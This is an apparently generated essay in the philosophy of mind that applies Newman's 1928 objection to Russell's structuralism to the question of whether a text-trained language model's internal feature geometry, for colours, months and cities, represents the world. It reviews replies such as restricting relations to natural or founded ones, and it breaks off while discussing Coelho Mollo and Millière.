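# Newman's objection and the structure that language models inherit from text

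## What does it mean to say that a language model's features resemble the world?

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science gives knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that one can arrange any collection with enough members to have any structure one likes, so a description of pure structure conveys little about the thing described. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that are laid out like the colour wheel, the calendar or a map, and some conclude that the models represent colours, months and places. Newman's objection applies to that conclusion if the patterns resemble these things only in structure.

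### Tokens, vectors and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions, often over trillions of words. Here, a text-trained model is one whose training data, inputs and outputs are text only. Nobody shows such a model what the words are about. Many current systems also process images, and some control robots, which gives them other links to the world.

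The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Each layer revises the list based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" has different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". These lists are called activation vectors. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, we can treat each number as a coordinate. Each vector is then a point in the model's activation space, which has as many dimensions as the layer has units.

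Two points in such a space can be near or far apart. A common measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The vectors for "country", "town" and "city" might lie close together, with those for "income", "payment" and "costs" in a separate cluster some distance away. The step from one point to another also has a direction, and a similar step may connect other pairs of points. In an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen".

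A feature is a direction, region or pattern in activation space that may represent something. Researchers often find features by fitting a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a property such as latitude from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but representation also requires the possibility of error. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall but don't represent it, because they can't be wrong about it.

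A representation can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner use a frog as an example. Flies usually trigger a certain state in the frog's nervous system, but occasionally a bee does. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be wrong. So philosophers usually say that a state represents what it is supposed to track, and they appeal to evolution or learning to determine what that is.

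Millière and Buckner describe how one could test whether a language model has misrepresented something. Suppose that a sentence has a singular subject and the model continues it with a plural verb. A probe for grammatical number classifies the model's activations as "plural". Researchers then shift the activations towards "singular", leaving everything else alone, and the model produces a singular verb. This is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. But the test assumes a theory on which the activation pattern is about grammatical number, and the probe does not provide that theory.

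### Likeness between patterns

According to an old view, a representation is about something because it resembles it. Vectors can't do this literally, since a list of numbers can't be red or lie in France, but the relations among vectors can match the relations among the things they represent. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism. They argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

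The more general notion is structural correspondence, a pairing of two sets of items under which relations among the first match relations among the second. Formally, it is a function *f* that takes each item *a* of the first set to an item *f(a)* of the second, such that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b* exactly when *f(a)* stands in relation *S* to *f(b)*. *R* and *S* can be quite different relations, such as distance in activation space and difference in hue. The correspondence is an isomorphism if the pairing is one-to-one and the match is perfect, but real cases are approximate.

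Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a language model's vectors for "red" and "orange" are 0.2 apart, those for "red" and "blue" 0.6, and those for "orange" and "blue" 0.7. Suppose also that people judge red and orange to be the most alike of the three pairs of colours, and orange and blue the least alike. The vectors resemble the colours only in that, when we pair each vector with the colour its word names, the order of the distances between the vectors matches the order of the differences between the colours.

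Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found a case in which likeness between patterns clearly differs from likeness between individual vectors. They compared two sets of vectors from one model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. One set represented 18 words and phrases for states of water, from "ice" to "steam", and the other represented temperatures in degrees Celsius. To get each vector, they averaged the model's activations over texts that express the concept and subtracted the average over texts that do not. They call the difference between two of these vectors a move, such as the move from icy water to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C.

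Water moves were, on average, nearly at right angles to their temperature counterparts (mean cosine 0.07), so the agreement cannot come mainly from a shared "warmer" direction. But where two water moves resembled each other, the corresponding temperature moves tended to do so too. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. They had chosen the real pairing themselves, by giving each water word a nominal temperature, and did not search through the alternatives. The result is therefore evidence that a sensible pairing fits much better than random ones, but it does not show that the geometry alone determines which word goes with which temperature.

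### From the world to the features

A network trained only on text can have vectors for colours or cities that are in the right arrangement. The usual explanation starts with relations between things in the world, such as Lyon being nearer to Marseille than to Lille. People see, measure or hear about these relations, and their writing reflects them, sometimes in plain statements but more often in which words appear together. Training then fits the network to those patterns. Structure in a model's features is inherited if it is there because human writers' descriptions had it. A model whose vectors fell into the shape of France by luck would have the structure without having inherited it.

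There is evidence for the separate links. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) examines the step from seeing to describing. It compares people's similarity judgements of photographed scenes with their judgements of sentences describing those scenes, and finds that the two sets share structure. So descriptions preserve much of how scenes relate to one another.

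The step from text to features is better understood, at least for simple cases. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied the names of the months, among other things. If *P(i)* is how often month *i* occurs in text and *P(i,j)* is how often months *i* and *j* occur close together, the ratio *P(i,j)* / (*P(i)P(j)*) measures how much more often the two occur close together than they would by chance. In real text this ratio depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between the months, so May and June are about as closely associated as October and November.

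Karkada and colleagues proved that, in simple word-embedding models, which learn from such pair counts alone, this symmetry forces the vectors to vary as waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month number *m* the coordinates cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12), multiplied by a constant, so the twelve points lie on a circle. Faster waves add smaller variations. Large language models show much the same shape.

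In the word-embedding models, the circle survives even when the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months together. Their explanation is that many other words also become more or less frequent with the time of year, so the vocabulary as a whole reflects the season. This supports the idea of a chain, since something behind the text is organising it. But the proof derives the geometry from the counts, so a corpus with the same counts and a different cause behind them would produce the same circle.

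Language models also inherit this structure incompletely, because their features are unlikely to capture what people seldom manage to say. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), a statistical model uses only representations derived from language to predict people's ratings of how strongly a concept involves each of the senses. It recovers part of the structure of the ratings, and does better for vision than for taste and smell, which are harder to put into words.

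### What the features could be about

A language model's features might represent any link in the chain: the world itself (cities, colours, months), human conceptions of the world (how people perceive things and what they believe about them), or the statistics of text (which tokens tend to occur with which). To the extent that structure has been passed along the chain, all three share it, and features that match one also match the others. The match therefore does not show which of the three the features represent. Williams raises this problem for colour. A model's features may correspond to the colours only because they track how people use colour words, and that usage happens to mirror the colours.

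Whether a model's features are about the world, people's beliefs or text determines what would count as a mistake. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Williams uses the case to distinguish two descriptions of the model's task, but it also distinguishes these three possibilities. The relevant features are now wrong if they are about Poland, but still right if they are about what most people believe or which word usually comes next. If, some months later, everyone has heard the news but the accumulated text still pairs Poland with Warsaw, the features are also wrong about people's beliefs but still accurate about the text.

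Structure alone does not determine whether a model's features misrepresent Poland or represent something else. If features were about whatever they fitted best, a misfit with Poland would only be a reason to look for a better-fitting target, and nothing would count as an error. Features can be wrong about Poland only if something besides fit makes them about Poland, just as a map can put a Polish town in the wrong place only if it is already a map of Poland.

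It is also easy to confuse one candidate with another. The wavelengths of visible light form a line with two ends, while the colour wheel, which joins violet to red through purple, is a product of human vision. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) finds colours arranged in a circle inside text-trained models, which matches how people see colours rather than the physics of light. Even that match may be loose. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reports that the arrangement of colour descriptions agrees much better between languages than it does with a standard measure of perceived colour difference, which suggests that the arrangement reflects colour language more than colour perception.

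Some would accept a resemblance to human conceptions of the world. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) grants that a vector for "dog" is nothing like a dog and bases the argument on second-order similarity. Søgaard then distinguishes weak referential semantics, a link from words to the world as we represent it, from strong referential semantics, a link to the world in itself, and argues that the evidence supports at least the weak kind. On this view, people also generally reach things only through some representation of them. That may be so, but the problem largely remains, because a likeness to human representations is still a likeness of structure, and the statistics of text have that structure too.

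Resemblance matters less for a person or a robot, because sight and touch also help connect their inner states to things like coconuts. A text-trained model has no such contact with the world, and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, illustrated its position with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns alone. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick out either from a group of objects. When the other islander is chased by a bear and begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system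 trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's prediction about how language models would behave has not held up. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, how to fend off a bear with sticks, it produced nonsense, but current models handle such requests easily. Their worry about what the words refer to remains, since good answers might come from the statistics of text alone. Structural correspondence seems to offer a way around this worry, because it requires only that a model's features be arranged as things in the world are, not that the model have contact with those things. Williams replies that such correspondences are everywhere and, on their own, would make almost anything a representation of almost anything else, a worry that goes back at least to Newman.

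But the structure in a text-trained model came from people who were writing about coconuts, colours and cities, and who mostly meant those things by their words, so it is not just any structure that somebody managed to find there. Does its origin in human descriptions add the constraint that resemblance lacks?

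## What did Newman show, and what did he not show?

We can't tell whether human descriptions supply the missing constraint until we know what that constraint is. To identify it, we need to understand Newman's argument and the theory he was criticizing.

### Russell's structuralism

Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, asked how much physics can tell us about things that nobody perceives. He started from percepts, the patches of colour, noises and smells that make up a person's experience. Percepts have causes outside the person, but we can never compare a percept with its cause, so we can't tell whether the two are alike. Russell thought we could still infer something about the causes, because he assumed that different percepts have different causes. If someone hears notes of different pitches, the events that produced the notes must differ too, and we may suppose that they form a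 series ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, though we can't know what that property is in itself. Russell concluded that when we infer from perceptions, "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

For Russell, two relations have the same structure if there is an isomorphism between them, which is a one-to-one correspondence between the things they relate that preserves the relations. His examples were an accurate map and its region, a phonetically spelt book and the sounds of someone reading it aloud, and a gramophone record and its music. Relations with the same structure share all their logical and mathematical properties, so if one puts its items in a line, the other does too.

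Newman knew the theory well. According to *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness, 2012), he heard the lectures on which Russell based parts of the book and helped Russell prepare two of its chapters. In his reply, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), published in *Mind* in April 1928, he granted that the theory was attractive. It would give us a good deal of knowledge of the unperceived world, the kind a blind man can have of a picture from someone's description.

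Newman suggested, for example, that "matter consists of atoms" is a claim about structure. In his sense, the London Underground consists of atoms, because the best way to describe it is to give the design of each station and then a map that shows each station as a dot. He thought that whether matter is like this is a real question that we have to answer from the evidence.

### The theorem

Newman objected to the claim that we know only the structure of the world. If that were so, we wouldn't know which relation gives the world that structure, because that would be knowledge of something besides structure. We could claim only that there is some relation *R* under which the world has structure *W*. Newman argued that such a relation exists for any collection with the right number of members.

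Newman defended the point with an example of four objects. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a full proof and thanks the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland for it. The proof copies the structure from one set to another. In logic, a relation on a set is a set of ordered pairs of its members. For example, "north of" among French cities is the set of all pairs in which the first city lies north of the second. The proof starts with a set *S*, a relation *R* on it, and any other set *C* with as many members as *S*.

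1. Because the two sets are the same size, there is a one-to-one map *f* that takes each member of *S* to a different member of *C* and leaves out no member of *C*.
2. Define a relation *R′* on *C* that consists of all the pairs (*f(a)*, *f(b)*) for which (*a*, *b*) is in *R*, and no others.
3. If (*a*, *b*) is in *R*, then (*f(a)*, *f(b)*) is in *R′*, by definition.
4. Conversely, suppose that (*f(a)*, *f(b)*) is in *R′*. By step 2, it comes from some pair (*c*, *d*) in *R* with *f(c)* = *f(a)* and *f(d)* = *f(b)*. Since *f* never takes two members of *S* to the same member of *C*, *c* is *a* and *d* is *b*. So (*a*, *b*) is in *R*.

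Steps 3 and 4 together meet the definition of an isomorphism, so *C* has under *R′* exactly the structure that *S* has under *R*.

We can copy several relations in this way, or relations among three or more items. We can also copy distances, by setting the distance between *f(a)* and *f(b)* equal to the distance between *a* and *b*. So the geometry of a language model's features is no harder to copy than a simple ordering. If *C* has more members than *S*, we copy the structure onto part of *C*, which is the case Votsis proves. If we need only an approximate correspondence, the exact one also qualifies.

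### Four vectors and four objects

Suppose a language model's vectors for "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" lie in that order along a direction in activation space. Let *R* be the relation "comes before" along this direction. It consists of six pairs: cold–cool, cold–warm, cold–hot, cool–warm, cool–hot and warm–hot. Let *C* consist of four objects with no obvious connection: a teaspoon, the Moon, a bus ticket and the Eiffel Tower.

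If we match the four objects with the vectors in the order just given, *R′* consists of the pairs teaspoon–Moon, teaspoon–ticket, teaspoon–Tower, Moon–ticket, Moon–Tower and ticket–Tower. Under this relation, the objects have the same structure as the four vectors.

We could have matched them differently. There are four candidates for "cold", which leaves three for "cool", two for "warm" and one for "hot", so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 matchings. Each one puts the objects in a different order and so yields a different relation *R′*. Here are three of them:

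| "cold" | "cool" | "warm" | "hot" | The resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaspoon | Moon | bus ticket | Eiffel Tower | an arbitrary list |
| bus ticket | teaspoon | Eiffel Tower | Moon | from lightest to heaviest |
| bus ticket | Eiffel Tower | Moon | teaspoon | alphabetical, by English name |

The arbitrary list is a relation even though nobody has a use for it, because any set of ordered pairs is a relation. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 relations among them. Only 24 of these order the objects from first to last. Others arrange the objects in a ring or connect one object to the other three.

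Suppose someone tells you that a box holds some things and that, under some relation, they have the structure of the four vectors. You can work out that the box holds four things. You would learn exactly the same from hearing that, under some relation, they form a ring of four.

This is why Newman held that, on Russell's theory, all we can still discover about the unperceived world is how many things it contains. If there are enough events, matter consists of atoms under one relation and has a quite different structure under another, and Russell's theory gives us no way to say which relation is the right one. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, present this as the central point of the objection. They argue that we discover the structure of the world rather than stipulate it, so a theory on which such discoveries follow from logic and the number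 of things in the world must be wrong.

The claim that a language model's features resemble the world can fail in the same way. If it means only that the features have a certain structure and that things in the world have the same structure under some relation, it would be true however the world was arranged. Ketland makes this point about models in general in *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013). If representing the world takes no more than this, a model represents the world whenever the world contains at least as many things as the model does. By that standard, the circle of twelve month vectors that Karkada and colleagues explained would represent the members of a twelve-person jury as well as it represents the months.

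### What Russell conceded

Newman also considered how Russell might amend the theory. Russell could say that we know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be next to each other in space and time, and that we infer the structure which this particular relation gives the world. That claim would be informative. But Newman pointed out that we get our idea of nearness from percepts and would have to extend it to the inside of an atom. Also, if we can know one thing besides structure, it is hard to say why we couldn't know others.

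In a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928, Russell agreed that his claim that we know only the structure of the physical world was "either false or trivial". He was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this, and said he hadn't really meant the claim. He had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events belong to one space and time, and that a relation he called co-punctuality could hold between events of both kinds. Events are co-punctual, roughly, when they all overlap in some region. Since we can perceive this relation among percepts, we would know more than structure. Russell said he had not yet worked out how far this would protect him from Newman's objection.

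Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded less than he seems to. In the letter, Russell remarks in passing that a claim about the number of things is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini argues that he must have meant "not finite". If events form a well-ordered series, meaning they lie in a line and every group of them has a first member, then their number determines the structure completely when there are finitely many of them, but not when there are infinitely many. Russell's construction of space-time used infinitely many events, so on this interpretation he believed he had already avoided the problem.

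That seems a strained way to read the letter. Landini admits that Russell apparently checked the typed copy carefully and left the sentence alone. The sentence also makes sense as it stands, since an exact finite number of events would be a definite fact about the world. In any case, the escape would not work, because Newman's theorem holds for infinite collections too.

Russell never published a reply. Grattan-Guinness finds an echo of Newman's point in a passage of Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948) that doesn't name Newman. In it, Russell says that a statement about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content only if the relation that orders space-time comes from experience. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell never explained how we could know such a relation among things we don't perceive.

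Russell could at least appeal to a relation he perceived. A text-trained model perceives neither cities nor the distances between them, so if anything singles out the relations its features are supposed to match, it must be something other than perception.

### Removing only some of the words

Newman's paper attracted little notice until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. They also applied his objection to a more cautious structuralism, which philosophers often express with Ramsey sentences, named after Frank Ramsey. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, illustrate the idea with the law that bodies with opposite electric charges attract each other. To form its Ramsey sentence, we replace the scientific terms with variables and claim that something fits them. The law becomes "There are properties *X* and *Y* and a relation *Z*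 such that anything with *X* stands in *Z* to anything with *Y*." This sentence no longer mentions charge or attraction, and it is very easy to satisfy, since even a property *X* that nothing has would do.

Structuralists usually remove only the terms for things we can't observe, and keep ordinary ones such as those in "the needle moves". The Ramsey sentence can then be false, because the needle may not move. But Demopoulos and Friedman argued that we learn almost nothing from it about the unobservable world. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided there are the right number of objects.

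The Ramsey sentence implies that some interpretation of the theory fits the observable facts, and it adds only a number to that. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland complains that philosophers often misstate this result by saying that the sentence gives only a number.

The result matters here because someone might hope to establish what a few of a language model's features are about and rely on resemblance to determine what the rest are about. If we had somehow established what the colour vectors are about, we could reject any interpretation of the other vectors that conflicted with the facts about colours. But if we may still use any relation we like among things other than colours, Newman's argument applies to those other vectors much as before.

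### When structure is informative

Newman's result is easy to overstate because "we know the structure of the world" is ambiguous. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, we might know only that there are some relations that would make our theory true, in which case we know only how many things there are. On the second, we might know the structure of the relations that do hold among things, without knowing which things they are. Lutz argues that this second kind of knowledge would be far from trivial.

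One of Newman's examples shows the difference. He imagined a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers, so acquaintance forms a ring. Four people make six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. If you learn that acquaintance forms a ring among these people, but not who knows whom, you can rule out all but three of the 64. If you learn only that some relation forms a ring among them, you can't rule out any.

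Newman would have agreed. He wrote that the important statements about structure concern the structure that a definite relation sets up. The dispute is over whether someone who claims to know only structure is entitled to appeal to a definite relation.

Votsis argues that structuralists are talking about the system under investigation, and not just saying that some relation exists. Scientists discover relations among the things they observe, and infer that the unobserved causes have the same structure. Votsis adds that a fact can be informative even if we could have derived it without looking. We can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but it is still informative to count two piles of objects and get that total, because we might have miscounted.

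The comparison helps up to a point. Set theory provides every structure that a collection of a given size could have, and observation is needed to select one. But Votsis's reply relies on the causal link between what scientists observe and what they don't to tie the structure to one particular system. Such a link is an anchor, meaning something other than structural correspondence that connects a representation to a thing. With an anchor in place, we can learn a great deal about the thing from the structure.

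### Three questions about resemblance

People who say that resemblance is cheap may have any of three questions in mind, and Newman's theorem answers only one of them.

Newman's question is whether a collection of things can match the features and their relations under some relation among the things, where we may choose any relation we like. The theorem shows that if there are enough things, such a relation exists, however intricate the arrangement of the features. For example, if a language model contained a map of 5,000 cities with every distance right, any 5,000 grains of sand would match it under some relation.

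Ketland's remedy is to specify the relations, so that a model represents the world relative to them. Once we fix the relations on both sides, we can ask whether exactly one matching preserves them. If we use order along the direction for the four vectors and "colder than" for four days with different temperatures, only one of the 24 matchings preserves the order. If we compare the vectors with Newman's ring of acquaintances, none works, because a ring has no first member. If we compare two rings of four, eight work, because a ring stays the same when we turn or flip it.

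The theorem does not settle the matching question. Its proof starts with a matching and builds a relation to fit it. Here the relations are already given, and the matching has to fit them. A matching can fail to do so, so finding one that fits is a discovery. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled their pairing of water words with temperatures, they changed the matching but kept the same measure of likeness. The correlation weakened, and this result bears on the matching question rather than on Newman's.

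Even if only one matching works, another domain may have the same structure under equally good relations. This is the rival-target question. Frigg and Votsis give the example of three people of different heights, three books at different prices and three suitcases of different weights. "Taller than", "more expensive than" and "heavier than" are all good relations, and they give the three groups the same structure. Likewise, the vectors from "cold" to "hot" match four days ordered by temperature, but also the bus ticket, the teaspoon, the Eiffel Tower and the Moon ordered by weight.

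The theorem does not settle the rival-target question either. It guarantees that every domain of the right size has some relation with the right structure, but that relation may be an arbitrary list, which is not a serious rival to temperature. We need facts about the objects to show that they also differ in weight.

Russell discussed a problem of this kind. The theorems of a geometry may be true of points in space, but they are also true of lists of numbers, if we treat each point as the list of its coordinates. Russell called the physical interpretation the important one. Newman replied that Russell could justify this choice, because the physical interpretation involves our percepts and the numerical one does not. That test chooses between collections of things, but Newman's own problem, as Demopoulos and Friedman stress, is how to choose among the relations within a collection we have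 already settled on. The test would also give an unwelcome result for a model that takes in only text, because it would favour the statistics of text over the cities.

More detail in the features makes no difference to Newman's question, but it can reduce the number of rival targets. Almost any four things can be ordered by weight, price or age, so a simple ordering has countless rival targets. Very few domains have the pattern of distances among 5,000 cities under a natural relation, meaning one that reflects how the domain is really divided. The likeliest exceptions are people's beliefs and the statistics of text, which connect the world to the features, because they got the pattern from the cities. More detail may not rule them out.

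## Does the objection survive once the relations are specified?

Newman's theorem depends on counting any list of pairs as a relation. An obvious reply is to restrict which relations count. Philosophers have proposed several such restrictions since 1928, and we can test each on the features of a text-trained model.

### Real relations and important ones

Newman himself considered a reply that distinguishes real relations from fictitious ones. A fictitious relation's only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. The order teaspoon, Moon, bus ticket, Eiffel Tower is fictitious, while order by weight is real. The claim that the world has structure *W* may no longer be trivial if the relation must be real.

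Newman answered that real relations are nearly as easy to find as arbitrary lists of pairs. He took four things, called them a, α, β and γ, and looked for a relation that links a to each of the others but links no other pairs. We could list the pairs, but we could also say that two things are related if their names come from different alphabets, which is a silly relation but more than a list. This method requires only that the things have names, and anyone who knows one structure of the world can name each thing after the matching point on a map of that structure.

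The trick works even better on language models, because words supply the names. Any pattern among a model's vectors for city names can be used to define a relation between the cities themselves. For example, we can call two cities related if the model's vectors for their names lie within 0.3 of each other. This is a real relation between cities, just as having names of equal length is. Under it the cities match the vectors perfectly, even if the vectors are filled with random numbers. So we also have to exclude relations defined through the model.

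Newman expected his opponents to fall back on the claim that the world has structure *W* under an *important* relation. He saw no way to make sense of this, because on Russell's theory we know nothing about the relations among unperceived events except which events they connect. We therefore have no basis for ranking them by importance. Even with a workable definition of importance, he added, we would need evidence that some structures do not arise from any important relation. He expected the opposite, based on our experience of familiar things.

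Researchers who study language models have an advantage over Russell, because they know what the distance between two cities is and can explain why it matters more than a relation defined through the model's vectors. But Newman asked what we can know about the world. The question here is what a model's features are about, and a researcher's good reasons for caring about distance don't settle it.

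### Experience and nature

Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), often called the *Aufbau*, where he tried to define the concepts of science by structure alone. He proposed to count only "founded" relations, meaning those that we can experience and that are "natural" rather than made up. Because the idea is so general, he suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic.

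Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, reject the suggestion that foundedness is a logical concept. They point out that the concept of an object is just as general and arguably isn't a logical one. Logic holds whatever the world is like, so a purely logical concept could not rule out any interpretation of a structure. They treat foundedness as an empirical matter instead. A strict empiricist can then admit only relations that we observe with the naked eye, a more relaxed one can add those that we observe with suitable instruments, and a realist can admit whatever instruments detect. In each case we have to investigate whether a domain has a given structure under such relations. Bueno and Meier accept that this means giving up pure structuralism, since we now need to know which relations are involved.

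Distances between cities and differences between colours are founded relations for us. It is less clear which relations would be founded for a text-trained model. If it encounters anything, it encounters tokens, so the best candidates are relations such as which word tends to follow which. If we instead count as founded whatever our own instruments detect, we can also detect that the vectors for two city names lie within 0.3 of each other. We then have to rely on Carnap's other requirement, that the relation be natural, to exclude the relation we built from that fact.

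The philosopher David Lewis relied on naturalness alone to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued in 1980 that even a true theory of everything would not determine what its words refer to, because many interpretations would make it true. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) describes Lewis as accepting Putnam's reasoning but denying that all interpretations are equally good. In Lewis's view, some relations mark real divisions in nature, and only these are eligible to be what a theory's relation words refer to.

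Ketland turned this into a definition in a follow-up post, *Structural Representation Again*. On this definition, a model represents the world if it does so relative to some *natural* relations. Newman's objection then seems not to apply, because there are far fewer natural relations than relations overall. Gerrymandered properties, such as Ketland's example of being an electron or a cheese sandwich, are excluded.

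*The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) lists some known problems with this approach. Scientists may change their minds about which relations are natural, and we may need to know more than structure to tell natural relations from the rest.

With language models, it is also hard to decide how strictly to limit which relations count as natural. If only the relations of physics do, the colour wheel is excluded, because wavelength puts colours on a line, and so are national borders and capital cities. Some of the best-known correspondences between features and the world would then not be cases of representation. If we also admit the relations that psychologists and linguists study, the colour wheel qualifies because it reflects perceived similarity, but the tendency of words to occur together also qualifies, because linguists measure it.

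Ketland's definition also requires only that *some* natural relations fit, and weight is as natural as temperature. The naturalness requirement therefore excludes arbitrary lists but does not rule out the rival targets.

### Relations that carry over

In his letter to Newman, Russell answered the objection by saying that the same relation holds among percepts and among events that nobody perceives. Holger Lyre defended a modern version of this answer in 2022, which Kleiner quotes. Lyre argues that our sense organs encode the same relations of space and time that hold among things outside us. If two flashes reach the eye one after the other, for instance, the eye's responses also occur one after the other. We needn't search the outside world for a relation that corresponds to "earlier than", because "earlier than" holds between the flashes as well as between the eye's responses.

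Some relations also carry over into text, at least roughly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that word order often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and that words for closely related things tend to appear close together. But a writer can easily reverse the order of events ("She locked the door after the guests had left"). During training, the network also receives a whole passage at once, along with the position of each token. A higher position number corresponds to "later", but it is not the relation itself.

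Distance carries over into text even less. The number of words between "Lyon" and "Marseille" in a sentence is not proportional to the distance between the cities. If a model's features for cities have the right geometry, the model must have reconstructed it from other clues.

So Lyre's reply may help people, and perhaps models that take in video, but it does little for a text-trained model. Even for people, it relies on a causal anchor as well as likeness. The eye's responses carry information about those particular flashes because the flashes caused them.

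### What a claim about structure requires

Kleiner proposes to change what it means to say that something has a structure. Kleiner's main concern is the scientific study of consciousness, where the problem is practical. Integrated information theory, for example, maps a description of a physical system's state to a complicated mathematical structure, which is supposed to be the structure of the system's experience. If this means only that the experience has certain qualities and that some relation arranges them in the right way, then by Newman's theorem the theory specifies nothing about their structure except how many qualities there are.

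Kleiner builds up a stronger requirement in three steps:

1. For each relation in the structure, there must be something in the experience itself that goes with it, such as the felt similarity of two shades of red. This isn't enough, because nothing yet ties the felt similarity to one relation rather than another.
2. The two must connect the same number of items. Felt similarity connects two shades, so the relation must hold between pairs. But a great many different relations hold between pairs.
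3. The two must behave alike when the experience changes. The felt similarity must remain whenever a change preserves the relation, and disappear whenever a change does not preserve it.

Kleiner suggests applying the same test outside consciousness by comparing different ways the world could be under the laws of nature, which experiments let us sample. The test seems to exclude arbitrary lists. A teaspoon is heavier than a bus ticket, and that stops being true if we replace the teaspoon with a small feather. Nothing about the objects changes with our arbitrary list in this way.

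However, the statistics of text also pass the test. Given the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found, the association between the names of two months stays about the same if we shift both by one month, from May and June to June and July, but changes if we replace June with November. The association between the words therefore behaves like the interval between the months and is as real a property.

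Kleiner's test also rules out some very detailed relations. It compares changes that preserve a relation with changes that don't, so it needs a relation that some rearrangement preserves. Turning a circle of months preserves its order, but any rearrangement of "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" upsets their order, and any rearrangement of 5,000 irregularly scattered cities changes the distances among them. Kleiner concludes that a single relation with no symmetry cannot be the subject of a claim about structure, although several relations that together have no symmetry can be. A circle of months would therefore qualify, but a map of cities would not unless we broke distance up into simpler relations. That seems wrong, because a detailed map is much harder to match by luck than a circle.

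Isaac keeps the definition of isomorphism and examines how people use it. We can pair the natural numbers with the fractions one to one, but no pairing preserves their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. We could invent a new order for the fractions that makes the pairing work, but that wouldn't show that the usual orders match. Isaac thinks Newman and Putnam make a similar mistake. A claim of isomorphism makes sense only if both sides have a structure before we compare them, and we should accept it only if we have some reason to expect a match, such as a mechanism that produces one.

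Isaac's main example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew how the eye is wired to the brain, so they expected each cell to correspond to something in the visual scene, but they didn't know what. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then they accidentally pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. They had to discover the feature among the things that could affect the cell through the eye, and couldn't just make one up to suit it.

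On Isaac's view, relations count because investigators accepted them as candidates beforehand, whether or not they have a special place in nature. Research on language models often meets this standard. Someone who fits a probe for latitude, for example, has chosen latitude in advance and knows that training on human writing could make the model's features reflect geography.

But this mechanism has several stages, and the features could match any of them. Hubel and Wiesel could show a cat a line and then remove it, but nobody can present Lyon to a text-trained model except in words. Isaac regards the complaint that isomorphism is trivial as a confusion, but appealing to a mechanism that connects a representation to its target concedes much of that complaint, because such a mechanism is something besides shared structure.

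### Comparing language models with brains

The same dispute now arises over language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reviewed experiments on words for colours and places. They accepted that language models probably have features whose structure maps onto parts of the world, but denied that this makes the features refer to those parts. Citing Newman among others, they wrote that mappings between two sets of things "are trivial to find", so a theory that relied on mappings alone would trivialise representation. They think a mapping can contribute to reference if the features also have the right causes and history.

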